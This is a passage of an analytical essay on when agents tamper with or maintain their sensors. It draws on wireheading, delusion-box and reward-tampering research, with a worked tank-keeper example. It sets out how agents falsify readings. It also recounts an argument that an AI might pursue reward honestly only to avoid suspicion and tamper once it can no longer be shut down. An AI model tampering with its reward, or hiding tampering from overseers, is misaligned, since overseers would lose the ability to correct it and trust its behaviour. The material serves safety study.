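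This protection is incomplete because a reading can be unpredictable without being informative. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot already predict its environment. A box with a source of true randomness could keep surprising the agent forever. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, shows a similar failure with a source of noise in the world. A tile next to the agent's starting position in a small gridworld gives off random readings. Two agents that seek unpredictable readings stop exploring and watch the tile incessantly. A third agent values readings by how much they change its beliefs about which environment it is in, so it ignores the tile and explores normally. *On the Computability of Solomonoff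 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts agents that seek unpredictable readings from telling environments apart.

### How sure the reward-seeking agent must be

An agent that has not yet found a box may lose reward by looking for one. Ring and Orseau derive a probability above which the reward-seeking agent will take that risk. Let *p* be the agent's probability that a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward per step it expects if a box exists but goes unused.

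If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it does not. Trying is therefore worth at least *p*. If the agent doesn't try, it gets *r* in a world with a box, and at best 1 in a world without one. Not trying is therefore worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent is certain to use the box when

*p* > *pr* + 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

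For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It is 0.5 for an agent that otherwise gets nothing and about 0.91 for one that already averages 0.9. The threshold is higher for an agent that does well without the box because it has less to gain by using one.

The derivation compares the worst case for trying with the best case for not trying, so the threshold is an upper limit, and the agent may use the box at a much lower *p*. If it expected an average of *r* without the box in both kinds of world, it would try the box as soon as *p* exceeded *r*, which is 0.5 in the first example instead of 0.67. If a failed attempt didn't lower its readings, any chance of a box would be enough for it to try.

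Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for *p* to be as high as the argument needs. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they are written formally. He also notes that they don't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities. The arguments also assume that the agent has nothing to lose, which is no longer true in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, where agents can die.

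A full proof is possible if the agent already knows how to manipulate its readings. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) assume that one action, available in every state, always produces a reading worth the maximum reward of 1. Ordinary actions affect readings only by changing the world, and their expected reward is at most some number *b* below 1. The agent discounts each later step by a factor γ less than 1.

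An agent that manipulates its readings at every step gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes one ordinary action and then does as well as possible gets at most *b* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *b*, which is always positive, so the agent manipulates its readings even if honest work would earn almost as much. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reaches the same conclusion about an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward.

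Neither proof assigns a penalty to the manipulation. In the tank example, a keeper who waits after "normal" has about a 0.12 chance (1 − *b*) of a bad second reading. Multiplying this by the 10 at stake gives 1.22, the largest penalty the keeper will accept to jam the gauge.

### Where the reading enters the calculation

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward agent and a world-caring agent side by side. In their example, an agent plays chess while a judge watches the board and awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives the award through a sensor that it can alter. Let *B*(*s* | *a*) be its probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) its probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. The value of an action to each agent is

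reward agent: Σ<sub>*s*,*r*</sub> *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *r*

world-caring agent: Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *B*(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*s*)

The state includes the condition of the sensor as well as the position on the board. Suppose honest play wins 7 games in 10 and loses the rest, for an expected reward of 0.4. If the reward agent makes the sensor always read 1, its expected reward is 1 even if it then loses every game. The other agent's formula does not include the received reward, and changing the sensor does not improve that agent's position on the board.

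An agent can end up with the reward agent's priorities even if its designers wanted it to care about the board. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that uses rewards as evidence of which positions are good. If it receives *r* in state *s*, it concludes that *s* has utility *r*, even if it has forged the reward. It therefore values each action exactly as the reward agent does, and has the same reason to alter the sensor. Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by ruling out any action that would make the agent's predictions of reward inconsistent with its beliefs about what is valuable. Fixing the sensor at 1 is such an action, because the agent would be certain of receiving 1 without being certain that the position was a win.

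### From action to reward through the sensor

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a gridworld in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area, whether or not they are real.

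Two other tiles let the agent change what it sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to part of its view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent could push the only real diamond into the goal area in a few steps, but it gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

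In the causal influence diagram, one path runs from the agent's action to the sensor map, then to the reading and the reward. Another runs from the action to the position of the real diamond, then to the reading and the reward. The designers wanted the agent to earn its reward along the second path, but the reward depends only on the reading, which the action can affect by either path.

As before, such a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that if a diagram has a path from the decision through some item to utility, at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram gives the agent an incentive to influence that item, though another set might not. For example, if jamming the gauge lowers the keeper's payoff by 1, the keeper always jams it, and if jamming lowers the payoff by 5, the keeper never does.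 The diagram has the same arrows in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues give another example in the gridworld, a rule that rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. The reward can still depend on the agent's history of readings and actions, so the path through the sensor map remains in the diagram, but an agent that stops to collect fake pictures gets no reward. They don't expect such a rule to be useful in practice, because a designer who knew the exact route could program the agent to follow it.

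The keeper's price limits also assume an agent that correctly maximises its expected utility. An agent that learns by trial and error may tamper even when doing its task would serve it better. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had simulated needs that grew over time, and earned extra reward for relieving them. In some training runs, they could reset the needs directly, as if by pressing a button.

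The extra reward from pressing the button has an upper limit in each episode, and in every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by completing the task than by only pressing the button, however often. The best strategy was to press once or twice and still reach the goal. In a simplified version of the task, even this stopped being worthwhile when the penalty for each press exceeded about 0.01 or 0.04, depending on how fast the needs grew. But the trained agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their choices stayed close to random, which suggests they had failed to learn the task rather than found a better plan. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents learned the task in every run.

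## When does an agent that cares about the world neglect or skew its sensors?

A keeper who cares about the world can have good reasons to let a gauge jam, or to swap it for one that nearly always reads "normal", even though either act makes the keeper look like someone who cares only about readings. A sensor is useful to this keeper only if it improves a decision, and the sensor that improves decisions most may err mainly in one direction. In some situations, the keeper would even accept a loss to avoid seeing a reading.

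### When a reading is worth nothing

The second gauge reading arrives after the keeper's last choice, so it can't affect what the keeper does. A keeper who cares about the world would therefore let someone jam the gauge at that point for any payment, however small. The first reading would be just as useless to a keeper who had run out of repair materials.

A reading that never changes what the agent does is also worthless, as with the gauge that was right only 6 times in 10. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, give a formula for the value of an alarm to an agent that simply adds up expected gains and losses. Let π be the probability of the bad event, *L* the loss it causes and *c* the cost of protection. The alarm misses a fraction *m* of bad events and sounds in a fraction *f* of safe situations. Its value is

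*V* = max[0, min(*c*, π*L*) − π(1 − *m*)*c* − (1 − π)*fc* − π*mL*].

Without an alarm, the agent must either always protect itself or never do so, and its expected loss is min(*c*, π*L*). The other terms are the losses from justified protection, false alarms and misses. For the tank, with a repair cost of 3, the formula gives 2 − 0.54 − 0.24 − 0.20 = 1.02, the same value the gauge had before. The zero applies to alarms that the agent does better to ignore.

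With the tank's other figures unchanged, the gauge has positive value only if a repair costs between about 0.27 and 6.92. Below that range, the keeper repairs the tank even when the gauge reads "normal". Above it, the keeper waits even when the gauge reads "low". In both cases the keeper can care a great deal about the tank and still have no reason to look at the gauge.

An agent that can already predict the state doesn't need readings either. If nothing unexpected ever happened in the world of Hibbard's first example, the agent could find its place in the repeating sequence and guess correctly forever, even with its readings overwritten. It would have no reason to turn on the switch that overwrites them unless doing so brought some benefit, but even a small saving of power would be reason enough. The agent would have to be completely confident in its model, though. Hibbard expects that agents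 in the real world should keep learning their models, perhaps by alternating between pursuing their goals and gathering information, so they would still have a use for their sensors.

Upkeep can also cost more than it is worth. If the gauge drifts from 90% to 85% accuracy, the keeper's expected utility falls from 9.02 to 8.83, so a service that restores the accuracy is worth 0.19. If the service costs 0.25, the keeper will neglect the gauge despite caring only about the tank and the bills.

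An agent that cares about the world may still turn off an alarm because the alarm itself is disruptive. Ugarov and colleagues give the example of the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. The rig's managers had kept the general safety alarm off because they did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and this may have added to the death toll. Even if the decision was terrible, it is not evidence that the managers preferred a silent alarm to a safe rig.

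### Two lopsided gauges

So far the gauge has been equally reliable whether the tank holds or leaks. Now suppose the keeper can choose between this even gauge and two others. A cautious gauge never misses a leak but reads "low" for 15% of sound tanks. A rosy gauge never gives a false alarm but misses 55% of leaks. The table shows what happens in 100 typical episodes and the keeper's expected utility at two repair costs.

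| Gauge | False alarms | Missed leaks | Correct readings | "Normal" readings | Utility, repair costs 3 | Utility, repair costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 8 | 2 | 90 | 74 | 9.02 | 8.24 |
| Cautious | 12 | 0 | 88 | 68 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Rosy | 0 | 11 | 89 | 91 | 8.63 | 8.36 |

The even gauge is correct most often, but it isn't the best choice at either repair cost. When a repair costs 3, a false alarm wastes 3, and a missed leak loses 7 because the agent misses out on the 10 for a sound tank but saves the 3 for the repair. Over 100 episodes, the even gauge's errors lose 8 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 38, and the cautious gauge's errors lose 12 × 3 = 36. When a repair costs 6, a false alarm wastes 6 and a missed leak loses 4, so the even gauge's errors lose 56 and the rosy gauge's errors lose 44.

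At the higher repair cost, a world-caring keeper would pay up to 0.12 per episode to replace the even gauge, which reads "normal" 74% of the time, with the rosy gauge, which is less accurate and reads "normal" 91% of the time. The keeper would prefer the rosy gauge until it missed almost 70% of leaks. The rosy gauge is useful because its rare "low" readings are always right, so the keeper never pays 6 to repair a sound tank.

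This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which ranks two sensors for every decision only if one is a garbling of the other. The rosy gauge is not a garbling of the even one. The even gauge sometimes reads "low" for a sound tank, so anyone working only from its readings would either give some false alarms or never write "low". The even gauge is not a garbling of the rosy one either. Catching 90% of leaks with the rosy gauge would require changing about 82% of its "normal" readings to "low", which would cause false alarms for about 82% of sound tanks. Similarly, cutting the cautious gauge's false alarms from 15% to 10% would require changing a third of its "low" readings to "normal", which would leave a third of leaks unreported.

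The share of correct readings measures how useful a gauge is for guessing the tank's condition, which is a different decision from whether to make repairs. If the keeper got 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, the even gauge would be the best of the three, although it is worse for deciding on repairs.

Most real warning systems measure something continuous and give a warning when it passes a threshold, as Ugarov and colleagues explain, so a keeper may be able to turn one gauge into another by moving the threshold. If a tank gauge reads "low" whenever a float falls below a mark, lowering the mark produces fewer false alarms and more missed leaks. Each setting is a garbling of the float's exact height, but neither need be a garbling of the other. A keeper who lowers the mark may therefore be improving the gauge, even though it will show "normal" more often. But a keeper who leaves the mark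 alone and paints over some of the "low" readings only loses information.

Lopsided sensors can be especially useful in groups. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers* (Kesavareddigari, 2020) compares reporters who favour neither of two outcomes with reporters who err only in favour of one, at the same overall error rate. A rational user does better with the fully biased reporters, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of reporters. Suppose a tank is as likely to leak as to hold. A gauge that errs 10% of the time in either state and a gauge that misses 20% of leaks but gives no false alarms are both wrong 10% of the time overall. With three independent gauges of the first kind, the best rule is to follow the majority, which is wrong 2.8% of the time. With three of the second kind, any "low" reading proves a leak, so the keeper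 is wrong only if the tank leaks and all three gauges miss it, which happens 0.4% of the time.

### The smoke-detector principle

Like the cautious gauge, the body's defences, such as pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety, often respond when nothing is wrong. Nesse gives an evolutionary explanation in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). If a response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from being caught unprepared. The keeper's threshold of 0.3 for a repair has the same form. It is the repair cost of 3 divided by the 10 that a sound tank is worth.

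In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, so the animal should run if there is more than a 1% chance that the noise came from a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and still be normal. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, and the overall share would be lower because some noises are much stronger evidence of a lion. Even so, a system that serves the animal's survival as well as possible can be wrong most of the times it responds.

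The principle covers cases where responding sacrifices little and failing to respond is disastrous. The rosy gauge suits the opposite case, where responding sacrifices more than half of what it protects. Better evidence reduces the need for either kind of skew. Nesse notes that as danger becomes easier to tell from noise, false alarms can become rarer without any loss of safety.

People don't always choose alarms by this arithmetic. Ugarov and colleagues let 207 subjects bid for warning signals before deciding whether to pay $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss. The subjects overpaid for poor signals and underpaid for good ones, and their bids best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike. So a person who chooses a badly skewed sensor may have miscalculated, whatever their goal is.

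### Advisers who share the decision maker's bias

The political scientist Randall Calvert applied similar reasoning to advice in *The value of biased information* (1985). He argued that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advisers who share their leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, uses foreign policy to explain why. If an adviser who was expected to favour a proposal opposes it, the leader learns that something is seriously wrong with it, which a neutral adviser's opposition would not show.

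*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model and allows an exact calculation. A policy maker must decide whether to start a project. Its value to her is *p* + ε, where *p* is her known leaning and ε is unknown to her and equally likely to lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser knows ε but can answer only "yes" or "no". An adviser with leaning *a* says "yes" whenever *a* + ε is positive.

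Suppose that *p* is 4 and *t* is 10. Without advice, the policy maker starts the project and expects 4. With a neutral adviser (*a* = 0), she expects 4.5, but this adviser says "no" even when ε is between −4 and 0, where the policy maker would still want the project. An adviser who shares her leaning of 4 says "no" only when she would not want the project, so she expects 4.9, as much as if she knew ε exactly. She would ignore an adviser whose leaning was below −2, because she would still expect the project to be worthwhile after that adviser's "no".

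A yes-or-no answer can separate only two cases, and the adviser's bias determines where the line between them falls. The policy maker sets that line by choosing her adviser, as a keeper does by setting the mark on the float. A like-minded adviser helps her most in deciding about the project, even though choosing one might look like a wish for reassurance.

The result depends on the adviser already being informed. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) consider advisers who must gather evidence before advising, and who want the same things as the decision maker but start with different opinions about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to investigate but discloses less of what they find. In their model, the best adviser disagrees with the decision maker at least a little.

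### When others react to what the agent knows

In all these cases, a free reading could at worst make no difference. Good's theorem no longer guarantees this if making the observation changes how well the agent's acts will turn out, as it can when other people are involved. Everitt and colleagues point out that an adversary may behave more cautiously on learning that someone has more information, which can lower that person's expected utility.

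Letterie and Swank work out a case in which the policy maker needs the approval of parliament's median voter, the member whose vote decides the outcome. This voter leans against the project but also hears the adviser's answer and reacts to it. In an example with the same figures as before, the voter's leaning is equally likely to lie anywhere between −7 and −1. A "yes" from the like-minded adviser is weak evidence for the voter, because that adviser says "yes" so often. Parliament then approves the project only a third of the time, and the policy maker expects about 1.63. If an adviser with a leaning of −3 says "yes", parliament approves about 92% of the time, and she expects about 3.37, which is close to the best she can do. She would have ignored this adviser if the decision had been hers alone.

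She therefore gives up the more useful source because of how parliament will react, even though she still cares only about what the project does. A defender of Good's theorem could reply that it covers only observations with no other effects, whereas her choice of adviser also helps persuade parliament. If she could consult one adviser privately and send another to parliament, she would no longer have to give up information to win the vote.

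Sources may also react to one another. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) considers agents who choose between a risky project and a safe one, and who may later face a court if the project causes harm. The court uses the part of their information that it can verify to judge whether they were biased. Such an agent has to consider how a report would look in court as well as what it indicates about the project.

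### When the agent expects to misuse the reading

The guarantee also fails if the agent expects to respond badly to the evidence. Suppose a repair costs 8 and the keeper knows they will panic at a "low" reading and treat a leak as certain. The probability of a leak after "low" is only 0.69, too low to justify the repair, but the keeper will make it anyway. The keeper's expected payoff is 7.72 with the gauge uncovered. With it covered, the keeper waits and the expected payoff is 8, so covering it is worth up to 0.28. A calmer keeper would ignore the gauge and have no reason to cover it.

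The philosopher Nilanjan Das argues that an agent can be in a similar position without making any mistake. In *The Value of Biased Information* (2023), Das imagines someone about to look at a wall. They are 99% confident that it is red and 1% confident that it is white but under a trick light that makes it look red. Das supposes that when they look, they will gain the evidence that the wall *is* red and become certain of it, even if it is white.

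They must accept one of two bets. The first pays 1 if the wall is red and nothing otherwise, and the second pays 0.995 in either case. Before looking, they value the first bet at 0.99 and prefer the second. After looking, they will value the first at 1 and choose it. They now expect that choice to lose them 0.005, so they should choose before they look. Das calls such an inquiry "biased" because it is certain to raise their confidence that the wall is red, whatever its colour. Calvert's biased adviser, by contrast, is useful because the adviser sometimes gives an unwelcome answer.

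One reply is that evidence can't be false, so a person looking at a white wall doesn't gain the evidence that it is red. Their confidence would then stay at 99% in the deceptive case, and looking would do no harm. Das answers with a second example. Someone is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. If the light is deceptive, they still learn the material by smell, which rules out the ordinary wood. If the smell is deceptive, they still learn the colour by sight, which rules out the white wall. Their confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood therefore rises to about 99.5% or more in every case, although all their evidence is true. They would prefer a sure payment of 0.9925 to a bet that pays 1 if the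 wall is both before they examine it, but not afterwards.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst replies that evidence can't have this structure. On his view, if two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one must include everything in the other. Das sees no good reason why a failure of sight should affect what someone can learn by smell. Another reply is that the person's evidence is only that the wall looks red. It would look red in either case, so they would remain 99% confident and keep the better bet. Das objects that people can also misjudge how things appear to them, and that this view of evidence makes it hard to justify any belief about the outside world.

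The last reply describes the tank keeper well, whether or not it is right about human perception. The keeper takes "the gauge reads 'low'" as the evidence and uses the sensor map to work out what that implies about the tank. Das's problem arises for an agent that treats the reading as a fact about the tank. Even that agent doesn't need to damage the sensor if it can make a binding choice first.

Philosophers have also proposed exceptions for agents that don't have a single probability for each event. Such an agent might say only that the chance of a leak is between 10% and 40%. Some decision rules for these agents allow or require them to refuse free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer rules that only allow refusal over rules that require it.

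### When the later self has different aims

Good's calculation uses the same utilities before and after the observation. Suppose instead that the keeper plans in the morning but does any repairs in the evening, when the work seems harder. In the morning, the keeper counts the work of a repair as a loss of 1, but knows it will seem like a loss of 1.8 in the evening. The keeper therefore wants in the morning to make a repair whenever the probability of a leak is above 0.10, but in the evening will make one only if that probability is above 0.18.

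Without a gauge, the probability of a leak is 0.20, so the evening keeper repairs the tank and the morning keeper's expected utility is 9. With a poor gauge that is right only 6 times in 10, a "normal" reading lowers the probability of a leak to about 0.14, and the evening keeper puts off a repair that the morning keeper would have wanted. The morning keeper's expected utility falls to 8.76, so they would give up to 0.24 units of utility to keep the gauge covered.

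The same keeper would welcome the gauge that is right 9 times in 10. When it reads "normal", the probability of a leak is only about 0.03, so the morning and evening keepers agree that no repair is needed, and the morning keeper expects 9.54. The keeper hides the poor gauge because it would give the evening keeper an excuse to skip the repair, and too little information to make up for that. Some people avoid information because it is painful, but the keeper does so to protect the tank. If the keeper could make a binding repair booking in the morning, the poor gauge could stay uncovered.

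## When does an agent that cares about readings keep its sensors accurate?

An agent that cares only about readings still has a reason to keep its sensors accurate if it cannot easily falsify the readings. It may then take better care of its sensors than an agent that cares about the world would, so well-kept sensors do not prove that their owner cares about the world.

### When the keeper cannot jam the gauge

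In the basic version of the tank example, the percept-caring keeper has no way to jam the gauge. Without a first reading, it would wait, and the second reading would be "normal" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, for an expected utility of 7.40. With a first reading, it waits after "normal", which is worth 8.78, and repairs the tank after "low", which is worth 6. The first reading is "normal" 74% of the time, so the keeper's expected utility is 0.74 × 8.78 + 0.26 × 6 = 8.06.

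The world-caring keeper also waits after "normal" and repairs after "low", so the two keepers make the same choice in every episode. Adding an option to jam the gauge doesn't change their choices if jamming costs more than 4, because the percept-caring keeper would never jam it at that cost. An observer who sees a keeper leave an unguarded gauge alone may therefore have learned only that jamming costs too much.

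The two keepers disagree at some repair costs. After a "low" reading, a repair raises the probability that the tank holds by 0.69, but the probability of a "normal" second reading by only 0.55, because the gauge can misread a sound tank. So the world-caring keeper would pay up to 6.92 for the repair, and the percept-caring keeper only up to 5.54.

The percept-caring keeper, however, values maintenance of the gauge more than the world-caring keeper does. A service that restores a drifting gauge from 85% to 90% accuracy is worth only 0.19 to the world-caring keeper, who therefore neglects the gauge if the service costs 0.25. The drift lowers the percept-caring keeper's expected utility from 8.06 to 7.42, so this keeper values the service at 0.64 and pays for it. To replace the 90% gauge with a perfect one, the world-caring keeper would pay up to 0.38 and the percept-caring keeper up to 1.34.

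The percept-caring keeper gives up more for accuracy because the truth is usually in its favour. The tank is holding at the end of 98% of its episodes, so most of its bad second readings are false alarms, and a more accurate gauge gives fewer false alarms. Similarly, a student who knows the material has a selfish reason to want the exam marked correctly. The keeper would do even better with a second reading that erred only towards "normal", but it will choose a more accurate gauge if that is the only improvement available.

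Metoyer found that opportunity made a similar difference to the trained agents with simulated needs. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agents succeeded in all 20 runs without the button that reset those needs, and in none of 20 runs with it. Again, a failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had found a better plan.

### Shared and separate channels

A percept-caring agent wants its readings to be favourable, and it also uses readings to decide what to do. In a *shared channel*, the agent is scored on the same readings it uses to make decisions. With *separate channels*, the two kinds of reading come from different sensors.

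Everitt and colleagues assume a shared channel in most of their analysis of agents that tamper with their reward inputs. They note that sharing "somewhat" weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need the information. In their diagram, a reading affects the current reward directly and later rewards through the agent's next action, so tampering may raise the current reward but lower later ones. If the agent uses a different sensor to choose its actions, it can falsify the readings that determine its reward without losing the information it acts on, so the overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

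The tank has only one gauge, but until now the keeper could jam it after seeing the first reading. By then the keeper had all the guidance the gauge could give, so the channels were in effect separate. To make the channel shared, suppose the keeper must decide before the first reading whether to jam the gauge, and a jam lasts for the whole episode. Jamming is still worth 10 − *c*, where *c* is the amount deducted for jamming, and leaving the gauge alone is worth 8.06. The keeper therefore jams the gauge if *c* is less than 1.94, even though it then can't tell whether the tank leaks. It needed that information only to get a "normal" reading, which the jam guarantees.

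Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver. The car can use the bug to appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Even if the car also navigates by GPS, that gives it no reason to keep the receiver accurate, because a car that has stopped for good doesn't need to know where it is.

Sharing has more effect if the agent needs accurate information to get something that a false reading can't provide. Suppose that if the tank is still leaking at the end of the episode, it runs dry and the owner dismisses the keeper, who then loses later "normal" readings worth 20. The keeper still cares only about readings, but how many good ones it gets now depends on the tank's condition.

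If the keeper can jam the gauge after the first reading, and that reading is "low", its options are worth:

| Choice after "low" | Gauge left alone | Gauge jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −10.38 | −3.85 − *c* |
| Repair | 6 | 7 − *c* |

The keeper repairs the tank in either case, so an inspector who looked only inside the tank would find nothing wrong. But the keeper also jams the gauge if this costs less than 1, to avoid the one-in-ten chance of a false alarm after the repair.

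If the keeper must instead decide before the first reading whether to jam the gauge, jamming it means choosing blindly between repairing and waiting. The better choice is then to repair every time, which is worth 7 − *c*. With a working gauge, the keeper expects 7.66. It therefore leaves the gauge alone even if *c* is 0, and would accept a jam only if it received at least 0.66 in return.

### An agent that can die

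Ring and Orseau reach a more general result of this kind in the second half of their paper, where an agent with a delusion box can die because its program is part of the inner environment, which can read and change it. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a *survival agent*, which gets 1 on each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The comparison is exact when two conditions hold. First, the only program that can replace the original is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero, so it gets no reward. Second, the agent's readings can hold both the falsified reward from the box and everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

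The reward-seeking agent sets the box to give it a reward of 1 on every step, so it receives 1 while its program is intact and 0 afterwards. The survival agent's utility follows the same rule, so the two agents have the same best course of action if they already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that an agent still learning about its environment will behave similarly, and identically in the limit, but they don't prove this.

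In the second condition, the reward-seeking agent receives its score and its other readings through separate channels. It falsifies the score but has a reason to keep the other readings accurate, because they can warn it of threats to its program. Those other sensors would therefore look like those of an agent that cares about the world.

The survival agent does not seek out all information, however. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

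Their claims about two other agents are less certain. The goal-seeking agent generally has to overwrite its observations to benefit from the box, and overwriting them would blind it to threats. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might instead pursue its goal in the inner environment and leave the box alone, unless that was more dangerous.

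Ring and Orseau consider a case where the prediction-seeking agent's replacement would pass on the true observations. These are hard to predict, so the agent again has a reason to protect its program. But it must observe the world to learn about threats, and this leads to wrong predictions. Ring and Orseau suggest that the agent may still find the box "quite appealing". Their conclusion calls the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents all "mere survival agents", which is a stronger claim than they support for the last two.

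The need to survive can also lead an agent to postpone tampering. Take the tank's original payoffs, and suppose that jamming does not itself reduce the keeper's payoff, but an inspector catches half of all jams and dismisses the keeper. While at least one more episode remains, a jam gains the keeper at most 4 and carries an even chance of losing at least 10. The keeper therefore leaves the gauge alone until the last episode, then jams it because dismissal can no longer deprive it of future payoffs. A long record of accurate readings would not have predicted the jam.

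*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. If people would shut down an AI system that they discovered tampering with its reward, the system would have to delay tampering until they could no longer stop it. Until then, it might pursue its reward by the intended means, but only to avoid suspicion. The argument applies to systems that aim to maximise reward far into the future, and training may not produce such a goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't seek it in use, especially in circumstances unlike their training.

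### Agents that value information for its own sake

The agents discussed so far want accurate readings only because they can use them. An agent can also value learning directly, as the knowledge-seeking agent does. In *active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, agents prefer particular readings but also prefer informative ones.

In Levine's account, the agent has a *goal distribution* *g*, which gives higher probabilities to readings it prefers. The *surprise* of a reading *o* is −log *g*(*o*), so a strongly preferred reading has a low surprise. If a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, for example, feeling cold is surprising and the creature puts on a coat. The agent favours the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is

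Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *E*[−log *g*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>)] − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *I*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>; *o*<sub>*t*</sub>).

The first sum is the total surprise the agent expects. The second is the *mutual information* between each hidden state and the reading that comes with it, or how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the reading. Levine notes that an agent that minimised only the first sum would be maximising an ordinary expected utility, with log *g*(*o*) as the utility of a reading. Such an agent would be percept-caring. The second sum gives an agent a reason to want an informative reading even if it has no decision left to make, a reason the world-caring keeper doesn't have.

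The tank example shows how far this protects the gauge. Suppose that the first reading is "low", that neither repairing the tank nor jamming the gauge carries a penalty, and that the agent considers only the second reading and what it reveals about the tank. If the agent waits, the mutual information is 0.32, using natural logarithms. If it repairs the tank, it is already certain of the tank's condition, and if it jams the gauge, it is already certain of the reading, so the mutual information is zero in both cases. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice for a weak and a strong preference for "normal".

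| Probability that *g* gives to "normal" | Waiting | Repairing | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

With the weak preference, waiting has the lowest figure, so the agent leaves the gauge working. It also doesn't repair the tank, which is probably leaking, because a repair would leave nothing to find out. With the strong preference, the agent jams the gauge. It switches to jamming when *g* gives "normal" a probability of about 0.62. An agent that values information can therefore falsify its readings if it prefers some of them strongly enough. Even an agent that protects its gauge out of curiosity may leave the tank unrepaired.

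*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives another, equivalent formula for expected free energy. It adds *ambiguity*, the average uncertainty about the readings once the states are known, to *risk*, the divergence between the readings the agent expects and those it prefers. Noise in a gauge creates ambiguity, but a gauge jammed at "normal" has none because its reading never changes, so only the risk term can count against jamming it. That term penalises jamming because *g* gives some probability to "low", which the jammed gauge never shows. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the preference for "normal" becomes absolute.

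### The dark room

The goal distribution differs from the agent's own predictions. If the agent instead measured surprise against its predictions, and placed no value on information, it would do best somewhere completely predictable, such as a dark, quiet room. This is the *dark room problem*, an objection to theories that the mind's basic aim is to minimise surprise or prediction error. The agent's sensors can be perfectly accurate in such a room, and it has no need to falsify their readings, because nothing happens there to surprise it.

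*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation. Thornton argues that if surprise depends only on how often different raw sensations occur, an agent should block out its senses or move to the least stimulating place it can find.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world as well as on its sensations. The sensations in a dark room vary little, but a creature that expects a rich environment will find them surprising and leave. Animals that evolved to live in caves expect darkness instead. This reply explains why most animals avoid dark rooms, but it gives little reason to think they would keep their senses accurate, because a sufficiently rich illusion could also meet their expectations.

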